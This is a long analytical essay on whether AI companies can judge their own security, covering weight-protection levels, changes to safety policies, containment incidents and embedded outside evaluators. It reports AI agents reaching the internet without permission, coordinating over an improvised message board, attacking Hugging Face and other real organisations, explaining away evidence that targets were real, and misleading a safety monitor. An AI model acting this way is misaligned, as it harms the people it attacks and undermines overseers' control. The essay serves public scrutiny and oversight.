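Preparing for a disaster is responsible, and a government that has to act within days will need advice from people who understand the models. Clark's fear of an overreaction is also reasonable. But lawmakers in a hurry tend to use whatever text is ready, as happened on a small scale when sponsors introduced the kill switch bill two days after OpenAI's disclosure. If companies have written most of the available drafts, they will have a lot of influence just when the public is angriest with them. Congress could reduce that influence by holding hearings on emergency powers now, while critics still have time to read the drafts and write their own.

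## Can AI companies be trusted to assess their own security?

State laws, the White House accord and the companies' safety frameworks all depend on a company's own judgement of how dangerous its models are and how well it guards them. Outsiders rarely see that judgement.

### What a company means by security

A company that calls itself secure could be making any of three claims. It could mean that neither outsiders nor employees can steal its model weights. It could mean that a model under test can't escape its closed environment, which engineers call containment. Or it could be rating the model's skill at hacking, which determines how much protection the model needs.

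A company can be right about one part of its security and wrong about another. In April 2026 a small group in a private online forum gained access to Claude Mythos on the day Anthropic announced a limited release. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) relayed the story from Bloomberg, whose unnamed source provided screenshots and a live demonstration. The group could use the model but didn't have its weights, so Anthropic could still cut off their access. Someone who stole the weights could run the model indefinitely and remove its safeguards.

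The usual scale for rating how well model weights are protected comes from RAND, a US research institute. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five security levels by the kind of attacker each should stop.

| Level | Attacker | Example | Rough resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | A hobbyist who tries passwords leaked from another site | Several days, up to $1,000 |
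| 2 | Professional opportunist | A lone hacker looking for any company with weak defences | Several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicate or insider | A ransomware gang, or an employee who copies the weights for a rival | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state, routine operation | A spy agency with the company on a long list of targets | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
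| 5 | Leading state, top priority | A spy agency told to get the weights whatever it takes | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The levels are cumulative, so a company at level 3 should also stop amateurs and opportunists. In 2024, Nevo and colleagues at RAND thought that nobody could yet reach level 5, which means being safe from a determined superpower, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. A company that claims to be at level 5 is therefore claiming more than they thought possible then.

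The know-how behind the models is also worth stealing, not just the weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies five similar levels to this know-how and identifies 44 ways to attack it. Know-how is harder to secure than a file because some of it can leak in a short conversation or from a glimpse of a screen.

### The case against self-assessment and the reply to it

A company that fails its own test loses money. Suppose a model would earn $1 billion a month, so three more months of safety work would cost its developer $3 billion. If releasing it now carries a 1% chance of an accident that does $500 billion of damage, the expected harm is $5 billion, and society should want the company to wait. But if the company would lose only $100 billion in the accident, its expected loss is $1 billion, and it does better by releasing. This incentive can affect an assessment even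 if nobody lies, because the evidence is usually unclear and staff can give the model the benefit of the doubt.

Outsiders also can't see most of the evidence, which partly explains the companies' low scores for protecting weights in the study of their White House commitments. Casar (2026), a Democratic congressman from Texas, asked Anthropic for the logs of its security incidents and didn't get them. Anthropic had a fair reason for some of the secrecy, since the logs could expose the organisations its models had broken into. But it had also assured him that the safeguards on its public models would have prevented the incidents, which he called "an assertion no one outside Anthropic can evaluate".

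Finally, a company writes its own thresholds and can change them, even after it has assessed itself against them. The company might still be honest, but its own assessment isn't enough for outsiders to rely on.

Companies can reply that they know their models better than anyone else does and have the most to lose if one causes a disaster. The first argument is strong. When Anthropic wanted to know whether its models had attacked anyone else, it searched about 481 million transcripts, which no visiting inspector could have done. The second is weaker. A disaster could ruin the company, but as the example shows, a company with a great deal to lose may still bear only part of the damage. It might also believe that a rival would cause the same disaster if it held back.

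So the argument depends on whether companies use what they know, which can be checked against cases where more evidence came out later.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo

An early dispute of this kind concerned the protection of model weights. Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team until the company dismissed him in April 2024. That June he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had written an internal memo the year before, calling OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign powers from stealing weights or key research secrets. He said he first showed it to colleagues and a few leaders, then sent it to a couple of board members after a major security incident some weeks later. By his account, OpenAI gave him a formal warning for sending it to the board, and later told him the memo was the reason he was being dismissed rather than warned again.

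OpenAI accused Aschenbrenner of leaking. He had shared with three outside researchers what he described as a brainstorming paper on safety with the sensitive parts removed. A spokeswoman told the *New York Times* that the concerns he raised "did not lead to his separation" and that OpenAI disagreed with his description of its security. She also said that OpenAI had dealt with an early 2023 breach and told its board about it before he joined. In that breach, a hacker got into an internal discussion forum, and OpenAI did not tell the public or the FBI. But Aschenbrenner described an incident that came after his memo, so either he and the spokeswoman meant different events or one of them had the order wrong.

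The public record doesn't settle why he lost his job. A dismissed employee has a motive to give an honourable reason for the dismissal, and the employer has a motive to deny it. The record also doesn't show how good OpenAI's security was, because neither the memo nor an independent assessment from that time is public.

### Anthropic's changes to its own rules

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, requires stronger protections for more capable models. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was the first model Anthropic released under the policy's third safety level. About a week before the release, the company narrowed the security standard for that level. The standard no longer required protection against "sophisticated insiders", by which Anthropic meant staff who had, or could request, access to systems that process the model's weights. Anthropic still promised controls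 against basic insider risk.

Anthropic described the change as minor. Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, was not so sure, because a large share of Anthropic's technical staff might have that kind of access. RAND's third level is also supposed to protect against insiders. Anthropic may well have been right that nobody could meet the old wording soon, but it reached that conclusion just as the wording was about to apply, when a company has the strongest motive to reach it.

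In February 2026, Anthropic made a much larger change. It dropped its unilateral commitment to stop training more capable models if it could not make them safe enough. The new version of the policy separated what the company would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that stopping while competitors raced ahead would help nobody. This is a serious argument, and it follows the logic of the payoff table. But it also means that the original promise was worth least in the situation Anthropic had made it for.

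In exchange, Anthropic promised regular public risk reports, with outside review in some cases. The first, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), considered whether its models might sabotage people's work. Its argument relied partly on experience with earlier models and on pre-release tests, and it found no dangerous, coherent goals in the models themselves. A long public argument is easier to criticise than a bare rating. By September, though, Anthropic had admitted that its pre-release tests had given no warning of how badly its models could behave.

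### The Midas Project's complaint about OpenAI

A company can also keep its rules but interpret them in its own favor. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "High" for hacking ability. OpenAI's framework called for extra safeguards on such models, to stop them from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI didn't appear to have added them. If so, the company had broken California's SB 53, which makes such frameworks binding, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

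OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had always meant the extra safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. It judged from indirect tests and its own experts' opinions that GPT-5.3-Codex could not do this, but conceded that it had no definitive way to measure such independence. Nathan Calvin of Encode, the lawyer whom OpenAI had subpoenaed the year before, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous.

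Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it. OpenAI's defence is weak by that standard, since it wrote the framework and could have corrected it before the release. However, it explained its reading in the safety report published with the model, which is better than explaining it only after a complaint. The dispute shows how much room a company has to interpret its own rules, but it does not establish that OpenAI broke the law, and California's attorney general would not say whether there was an investigation.

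### What OpenAI knew before its models reached Hugging Face

The July 2026 incident tested how well OpenAI could judge its own containment. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the test environment as "highly isolated" and said that its own security team had discovered the unusual activity. It credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the attack on Hugging Face's systems.

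OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) came out five weeks later and was much less flattering. In late May, an internal team had seen a model use a message board that agents had improvised and reach the internet without permission. Nobody made sure that the right people understood what this meant. In early July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service, and the staff who repaired it did not know what the other team had seen. OpenAI then resumed the tests. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, about seven weeks after the first signs, and the company connected the two events the next day.

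In May, OpenAI had the best information available but didn't use it. The company acknowledged that some early signals should have triggered an earlier response. It also said that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be true, but an attack is easier to catch when you already know how it happened. The monitoring OpenAI had at the time wasn't running on these tests.

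OpenAI also let three outsiders investigate, and they spent a total of six days on its premises (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). They stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in their report. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), they found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face directly over six days, when people had previously assumed it was one or two. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI deserves credit for letting outsiders establish this, because the public might otherwise have had to take the company's word for the size of the attack.

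On 28 July, OpenAI said it had found nothing else as severe. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company disclosed six more incidents on 16 September, along with a new process for reporting safety problems internally. These disclosures don't necessarily contradict the July statement, which was about severity, but they show that the public list was far from complete.

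### How Anthropic's account of its incidents changed

Anthropic began reviewing its own tests two days after OpenAI's disclosure. On 30 July it announced in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that a review of 141,006 test runs had found three incidents. Someone had mistakenly left internet access open in an outside partner's test environment, and Claude models had used it to get into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic stopped the tests on the first day of its review and told its partner and the organisations within days. The two organisations it had reached by then had not noticed the intrusions.

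Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. The models' prompt had told them they had no internet access, and they seemed to believe the systems they attacked were part of the exercise. Anthropic was somewhat reassured that its newest model stopped once it realised its target was real.

Little of this reassurance still held six weeks later. On 9 September Anthropic published a longer assessment that revised its account in three respects.

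The count of three incidents was wrong because the first search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth, from January, which went unnoticed for about seven months. Casar had asked a week earlier whether the company could say that there were only three. Anthropic then ran the search of 481 million transcripts, more than 3,400 times as many as in July, and found no other case as serious.

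Anthropic's explanation was also too favorable to the models. The company now thought the models had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real, and had been reckless about causing harm. Its researchers reran the worst case, which involved Claude Mythos 5, with stronger hints that the targets were real. The model mostly carried on until the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic admitted that it had been too confident in July about what the model believed, because it had relied entirely on the model's written reasoning.

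The newest model stopped the attack partly by luck. When the researchers reran it from the same point, it usually continued.

Anthropic published all of this itself, and few companies criticise their own first accounts so thoroughly. It also disclosed that one of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real. In a simulated version of that incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic partly answered Casar's doubt about the public safeguards by finding that one set of filters would have blocked all three original incidents and another would have blocked two. Anthropic ran these tests on its own safeguards, but it has since signed an agreement that gives METR wide access to investigate all four incidents.

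In between, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had said that the company's internal security "was not a contributing factor". This was accurate in a narrow sense, because the models went through an opening in a partner's environment and never had to break out of Anthropic's own. Since April the company had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and had cut the number of accounts with standing access to weights. But it had worked harder on preventing theft than on containment, where the failure occurred. Anthropic admitted in the same post that the effort had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners.

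Other companies had the same trouble. Google confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May during a test run by Irregular, a security firm that also built the tests in Anthropic's incidents. Willison noted that OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar incidents involving Irregular. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, reported that agents in one of its routine tests had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Anthropic noted that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so this was not a failure of containment. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that by September, AI companies could no longer guarantee that agents would stay inside their tests.

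### OpenAI paused while Anthropic said it didn't need to

The two companies drew different conclusions in August. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that its upcoming Astra model was "Critical". OpenAI's framework reserves that rating for a model that can either find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security rules, and later that month announced it was pausing some model work over safety concerns.

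Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reported that, days before that announcement, Anthropic had said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report. Anthropic also disclosed in the report that Mythos Preview had been available to contractors for about two weeks without filters that block dangerous biology, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic closed the gap within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took any weights. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models, but maintained that its arguments probably still supported a rating of "very low".

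The two companies' actions were more alike than their statements, which make one look cautious and the other complacent. Both stopped the work that worried them and continued the rest. Anthropic revealed in a 31 August post that it had paused some higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks and briefly stopped its internal hacking tests. OpenAI's restrictions on Astra hardly reduced its total reinforcement learning in the first week, though the company later kept its largest planned run on hold.

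OpenAI's decision is still better evidence of honest self-assessment than Anthropic's statement, because OpenAI gave itself a bad grade, accepted delays as a result and told the public. Helen Toner, who had been on the board that dismissed Sam Altman, called the pause a positive sign. But OpenAI announced at the same time that it was rewriting the framework behind the bad grade. Much of the framework dated from 2023, when the dangers were mostly theoretical, so a revision was reasonable. It would be worrying if the next version made it harder for a model to count as Critical. Andrew Freedman, who runs the safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that how long such efforts last and how strong they are would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify a model's behaviour internally.

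At the end of September, Mills (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents (*Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*). By then, OpenAI had paused training on its most capable models for the second time since July, according to Parekh (2026) (*Frontier AI 'Incidents' go from a Trickle to a Flood*).

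The count is alarming, but it covers episodes under investigation, and many may turn out to be trivial. Anthropic's September search flagged 9.2 million transcripts for a closer look and confirmed four serious incidents. The count could also be too low. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collected 24 cases from public documents, 21 from Anthropic and three from OpenAI. That split probably reflects how much each company publishes more than whose models behave worse. METR warned that it could not rule out much more severe incidents that companies had not reported or had not caught.

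### When outsiders could check the rating

A company's judgement of its model's hacking ability is the easiest of the three to check from outside, because a tester only needs to use the model, not inspect the company. In April, AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking skill. AISI gave it ten attempts at a 32-step simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Anthropic's warning about Mythos Preview therefore had some basis, although success on a weakly defended network is little evidence that the model could breach well-defended ones.

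The institute then built harder simulations with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, imitates a company network with a security design that experts had reviewed, and its builders did not deliberately include a way in. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models compromised the network without human help in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had placed one level lower, at "High", failed every time.

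AISI concluded that the result supports OpenAI's "Critical" rating for the two Astra models. This is unusually good evidence because the test divided the models the same way OpenAI's ratings had. Astra should have found the network harder to break into if OpenAI had exaggerated its abilities to attract attention, and Sol might have got in if OpenAI had played down Sol's abilities.

The test still has limits. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) stresses that the models ran with their cyber safeguards off, so the result doesn't show what a member of the public could do with them. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. The test also used one simulated company, while part of OpenAI's definition refers to "many" real critical systems, so it bears more on whether a model can plan and carry out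 a whole attack. And the test was beaten the first time out, as the title of Kovacs's *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (2026) says, so it can't show how much better the next model is if this one already wins every time.

A second outside test supports the same conclusion. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of the easy challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On the hard challenges, Astra solved 39% and Sol 17%. Neither model solved any in the top category. Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, which suggests that the difficulty labels are rough. Irregular's trouble with containment is little reason to doubt these results, since a firm can make containment mistakes and still score a test correctly.

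The Zero Energy result also raises a problem for RAND's levels. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per run was $168, well within the $1,000 that RAND allowed its amateur. The missing defenders and the extra access make the comparison unfair, and a real amateur would first have to get past the model's safeguards. But RAND measured attackers largely by the skilled people and money they could bring, and a model that supplies the skill cheaply makes an attacker's budget a weaker guide to what they can do. A company that rated its defences at level 2 a year ago may need to reassess them even if it has changed nothing.

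AISI's findings about Astra's behaviour were less reassuring. In September, after OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, AISI found that the model carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. AISI gave its verdict on the Critical rating later, almost three months after the release. The verdict could confirm OpenAI's judgement but came too late to inform the decision to release.

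### Which self-assessments hold up

Companies' assessments of their own models are best supported when they say a model is dangerous. AISI's tests supported both OpenAI's rating of Astra and Anthropic's warning about Mythos Preview. This is partly because a company has less reason to exaggerate a danger that will delay its product. But a frightening rating can also be good advertising, so the outside tests were useful. Far fewer checks have been published on models that companies have declared safe, where a mistake would do more harm.

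Detailed accounts of an incident, written weeks later from complete logs, have also been fairly reliable. OpenAI's August report and Anthropic's September one both contain embarrassing facts that no outsider could have found alone. Early accounts deserve much less trust. Anthropic's first count was too low and its first explanation too generous, and OpenAI's first statement left out the signs from May. Under a law like California's, which requires a report within 15 days, regulators will often get an early account, so they should ask for a second one.

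Companies' assurances about containment have proved unreliable. OpenAI trusted an environment that its models were already getting around, and Anthropic trusted a partner's environment without checking that it was closed. Companies also have a poor record when they decide that one of their own rules doesn't apply or should no longer apply. Anthropic's change to its insider standard and OpenAI's reading of its framework may both have been defensible, but each spared the company a burden it was about to face.

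There is hardly any evidence for judging how well AI companies protect their model weights. Anthropic says it has tightened access, and it may be right, but nobody outside the company has published a test of whether a criminal group or a spy agency could get in. The absence of a known theft is weak evidence of security, because a thief can copy the weights without removing the originals, so the theft could go unnoticed.

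## Should outsiders work inside the companies to check them?

Anthropic found the fourth break-in by its models only when it searched its own transcripts again, and nobody outside the company could have run that search. Greg Casar asked Anthropic how many times in the past year a model it used internally had acted outside its authorised container. Anthropic's reply did not address the question, and Casar complained about this on 2 September 2026. An outsider working inside the company with access to the logs could at least try to count these incidents.

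Ten days later, Dario Amodei proposed letting such people in as embedded evaluators.

### What Amodei proposed

Amodei wanted every frontier AI company to give a team of outsiders "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models and how the finished models behave. Anthropic needed them, he wrote, because although its own reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (2026), Brittney Ball treats that line as the essay's most important concession.

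Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests miss the damage a model can do inside the company long before its release. The danger also depends partly on the company's monitoring, which a tester can't judge from the model alone. Apollo Research has an interest in the argument because it hopes to do embedded testing itself, but the argument is sound. No test of a released product could have caught the prototype that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI never meant to release it.

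The evaluators would report largely to the public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reports that those at Anthropic would have the same access as its own risk-assessment teams and could publish their findings without its editorial control. Amodei's list of tasks does not include stopping a training run or a release, so evaluators who found something alarming could tell the company and the public but would have to rely on others to act.

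Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. The comparison makes his proposal sound stronger than it is, because a US bank examiner has a legal right to see the books, and the examiner's agency can fine the bank or order changes. Gyges (2026) objected in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR, the nonprofit Amodei named as an example, has no authority over Anthropic that the company can't revoke. That is correct, and a law is the obvious remedy. Amodei asked governments to require other companies to match Anthropic's commitment, and in November he included embedded evaluators among his principles for legislation.

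Legal authority only helps if supervisors use it. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, its supervisors had 31 open findings against it, and the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that they had not pushed hard enough for the bank to fix them. Evaluators without any formal power could easily end up with a similar list of unfixed problems.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a METR team had begun working with access similar to an employee's. The company was also working with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

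Anthropic's terms for METR look generous on paper. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools, and that Anthropic encouraged its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks. Anthropic gave up any veto over publication, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing the redacted material.

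On 5 November METR published two assessments based on unusually deep access to Anthropic. One examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The other, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

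Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it was removing confidential details that might help its rivals move faster. For this assessment it had the right to redact anything non-public, not just the narrow categories it had described three weeks earlier. METR could disclose which important evidence it had to leave out. It warned that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

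So the public has to rely on METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's. That is still better than before, because METR published the finding about the threshold even though it was awkward for Anthropic. Lawmakers could improve on this by having a few officials with the right clearance read the unredacted version.

### OpenAI's narrower pilot

On the day Amodei made Anthropic's commitment, Sam Altman promised to match it. Two months later, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). According to NPR, the pilot appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

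Each organisation has a defined task:

- Apollo Research has six people inside OpenAI for four months. According to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors.
- METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed in its largest reinforcement learning run. It can set its own priorities, but only within that run and the access the two sides agree on.
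- Transluce, a research group that builds tools for understanding AI behaviour, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and similar faults, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks OpenAI chose good partners and worthwhile questions but did not keep Altman's promise. He notes that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House accord and left out Altman's much stronger pledge. Goodfire's part looks to him a lot like contract work. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

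Under one of those conditions, Apollo Research can't publish what its evaluators learn by talking to staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned over lunch that someone had switched off a monitor for a week, and the logs were missing too, the evaluators couldn't publish the story without OpenAI's confirmation. The rule does keep rumours out of the reports, and Apollo Research may reveal that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI can also ask for the removal of confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

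The restriction to chosen tasks seems more serious given what went wrong in 2026. Before the Hugging Face attack, different teams at OpenAI had seen different warning signs, and nobody connected them. An evaluator free to move between teams might have done so, but one assigned to a single training run would probably have known as little as the people working on it.

The other four companies that signed the White House accord (Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX) have promised to hire an outside auditor by the end of the year. They can do that without giving anyone employee-like access.

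### The rift over carrying out the promises

The Financial Times reported in September that the promises the companies made that month had caused tension among their staff over how to carry them out, including worries about security (*AI bosses' safety push sparks rift inside OpenAI and Anthropic*).

Even people who support outside checks could have this worry. Anthropic had spent months cutting the number of accounts with standing access to its model weights. Security staff who have just taken access away from colleagues may reasonably ask why visitors should get it. The chief executives had also made their promises before anyone had worked out the details. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), published six days after Amodei's essay, Anthropic admitted that nobody had yet set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings.

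A company could also use security as a pretext for keeping evaluators away from embarrassing records. Outsiders can more easily judge whether a security concern is real if the company has to state which system is off limits and what danger access would create.

### Auditors, governments and rivals

The main alternatives to embedding outsiders in a company are auditors the company hires, government institutes, and rivals that test each other.

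| Design | Access | Independence | Power | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Staff, internal tools and models still in training | Weak if the company can end the arrangement | Publish, subject to redactions | High if each company needs a permanent team |
| Hired auditors | Whatever the contract or law requires | Weak if the company chooses and pays them | Report failures, which a law can punish | Moderate for a yearly visit, paid by the company |
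| Government institutes | Mostly the models, usually by agreement | Free of company money but not of politics | Whatever the law grants, often only advice | Paid by taxpayers |
| Rival companies | The other company's models | Each competes with the company it tests | Publish, if the agreement allows it | Low, mainly staff time |

Hired auditors are the most familiar kind of outside checker, and Illinois will require them from 2028. California lawmakers took up their own bill on independent audits in 2026, which OpenAI backed only at the last moment. Late support is weaker evidence of enthusiasm than early support, because a company that expects to lose a vote gains little by opposing the bill. It still has some value, since a company that has endorsed a bill will find it awkward to attack the law afterwards. The main attraction of a statute is that a company that cancels its contract with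 one auditor must still hire another.

Such a law has to define an audit, and Miles Brundage has been working on that since he left OpenAI. He founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes audits and auditing standards but does not audit companies itself. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Brundage and colleagues, proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of a particular system to continuous checking that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. These levels would make it harder for a company to present a week's visit as equivalent to a year of embedded work. They would also let lawmakers require a specific level, which the White House accord did not do.

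Government institutes don't need the companies' money, and they can use secret intelligence about attackers. But Britain's AISI can't block a release, and its verdict on Astra came almost three months after OpenAI released the model. Institutes also depend on politics. In 2025, the Trump administration dropped the word "safety" from the US AI Safety Institute's name and gave it a mission that put more weight on innovation.

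Rivals may be the most skilled testers, because they build the same kind of system. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran some of their internal safety tests on each other's public models and published the results. OpenAI found that Claude models often declined to answer factual questions they were unsure of, while its own reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the companies later came close to another agreement.

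Having two companies test each other's models is cheap and can turn up faults that a company has stopped noticing in its own. It reveals little about how the other company trains or monitors its models. Each company would also like to embarrass its competitor but knows that the competitor will be writing about it too, so they could easily become lenient with each other. Publishing the full test results, including the questions, would let outsiders see whether either had been lenient.

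### How much a second check adds

Suppose a company's systems have 100 serious flaws. Internal review misses 20 of them, and an outside check alone would miss 50. If the two checks fail for unrelated reasons, the outside check misses half of the 20 that internal review missed, so 10 remain.

Now suppose both checks rely on the same evidence, which the company collected, and 12 of the 20 remaining flaws left no trace in it. The outsider can't find those 12 however carefully she reads. She still catches half of the other eight, so 12 + 4 = 16 flaws remain.

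| Of the 20 flaws that internal review missed, how many left no trace in the shared evidence | Flaws that both checks miss | Combined miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10% |
| 12 | 16 | 16% |
| 20 | 20 | 20% |

In the last row, the outside check has accomplished nothing except to make people feel safer.

Skill can't fully make up for limited access. A perfect reviewer who sees only the shared evidence in the middle row would still miss 12 flaws, while a mediocre reviewer who can look anywhere would miss 10. If a company has to choose, it should therefore give evaluators better access before it looks for more skilled ones.

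Reviewers who depend on a company for evidence can repeat its mistakes. A reviewer who received only the transcripts from Anthropic's first search of its hacking tests would have confirmed the wrong count of incidents. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerned Anthropic's February risk report, also relied partly on evidence from the company: passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR could use this evidence to find weaknesses in an argument, but reviewers need to know what to ask to get good answers.

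Working inside a company helps evaluators because they can look for evidence that nobody thought to give them, though they can't find evidence that never existed. For instance, OpenAI's monitoring was not running on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack, so an evaluator inside the company might have found no alerts to read. But she could have asked why there were none, which a reader of the company's finished report is unlikely to do.

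### Trade secrets and spies

AI companies compete on details of training that a good evaluator would need to see. METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so its staff could carry an idea from one to the other without meaning to. Companies can reduce this risk by requiring separate teams and restricting when an evaluator may move to a rival. OpenAI's protocols for its pilot already include disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

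The companies also accept a much larger risk to their secrets, since researchers often change employers and take what they know with them. Jacob Coxon, for example, went from OpenAI to Anthropic. The industry withstands these moves, so it could probably handle six evaluators under a confidentiality agreement. Protecting secrets mainly harms the public, which gets reports that omit the best evidence.

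A spy is more dangerous than a competitor, and evaluators would be good targets for recruitment. Six evaluators would add only 0.12% to the number of people inside a company with 5,000 employees. But a spy who recruited one of them might learn about several companies at once, and the evaluators' job is to know where the weaknesses are. Their reports would be worth stealing for the same reason.

Much of this risk is manageable because evaluators hardly ever need to copy a model's weights. They need to question the model, read its training records and talk to the people who built it. OpenAI plans to use a secure environment on its own premises, and Anthropic issues its own laptops, so both can log what evaluators open. Companies could also vet evaluators as strictly as they vet staff with similar access. If the insider threat justified keeping out six people, companies would also have reason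 to worry about the thousands already there.

Evaluators could even improve security by testing companies' claims about how they protect model weights, which no outsider has done. A company would want computer security specialists for this, and they should not publish details of the vulnerabilities they find until the company has had time to fix them.

### Independence and the shortage of evaluators

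An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Anthropic wrote that its evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it for money. Accenture is an odd choice by that standard. It helps businesses and governments deploy AI, and in December 2025 it announced a partnership with Anthropic that would train about 30,000 of its staff on Claude. Damaging news about Claude would be bad for that business. According to Anthropic, the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. That is a lot of money, but it also gives them a shared interest in protecting the project.

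An evaluator has a lot of money at stake in its relationship with a client that might buy it. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned the idea down because it expected to be more valuable on its own.

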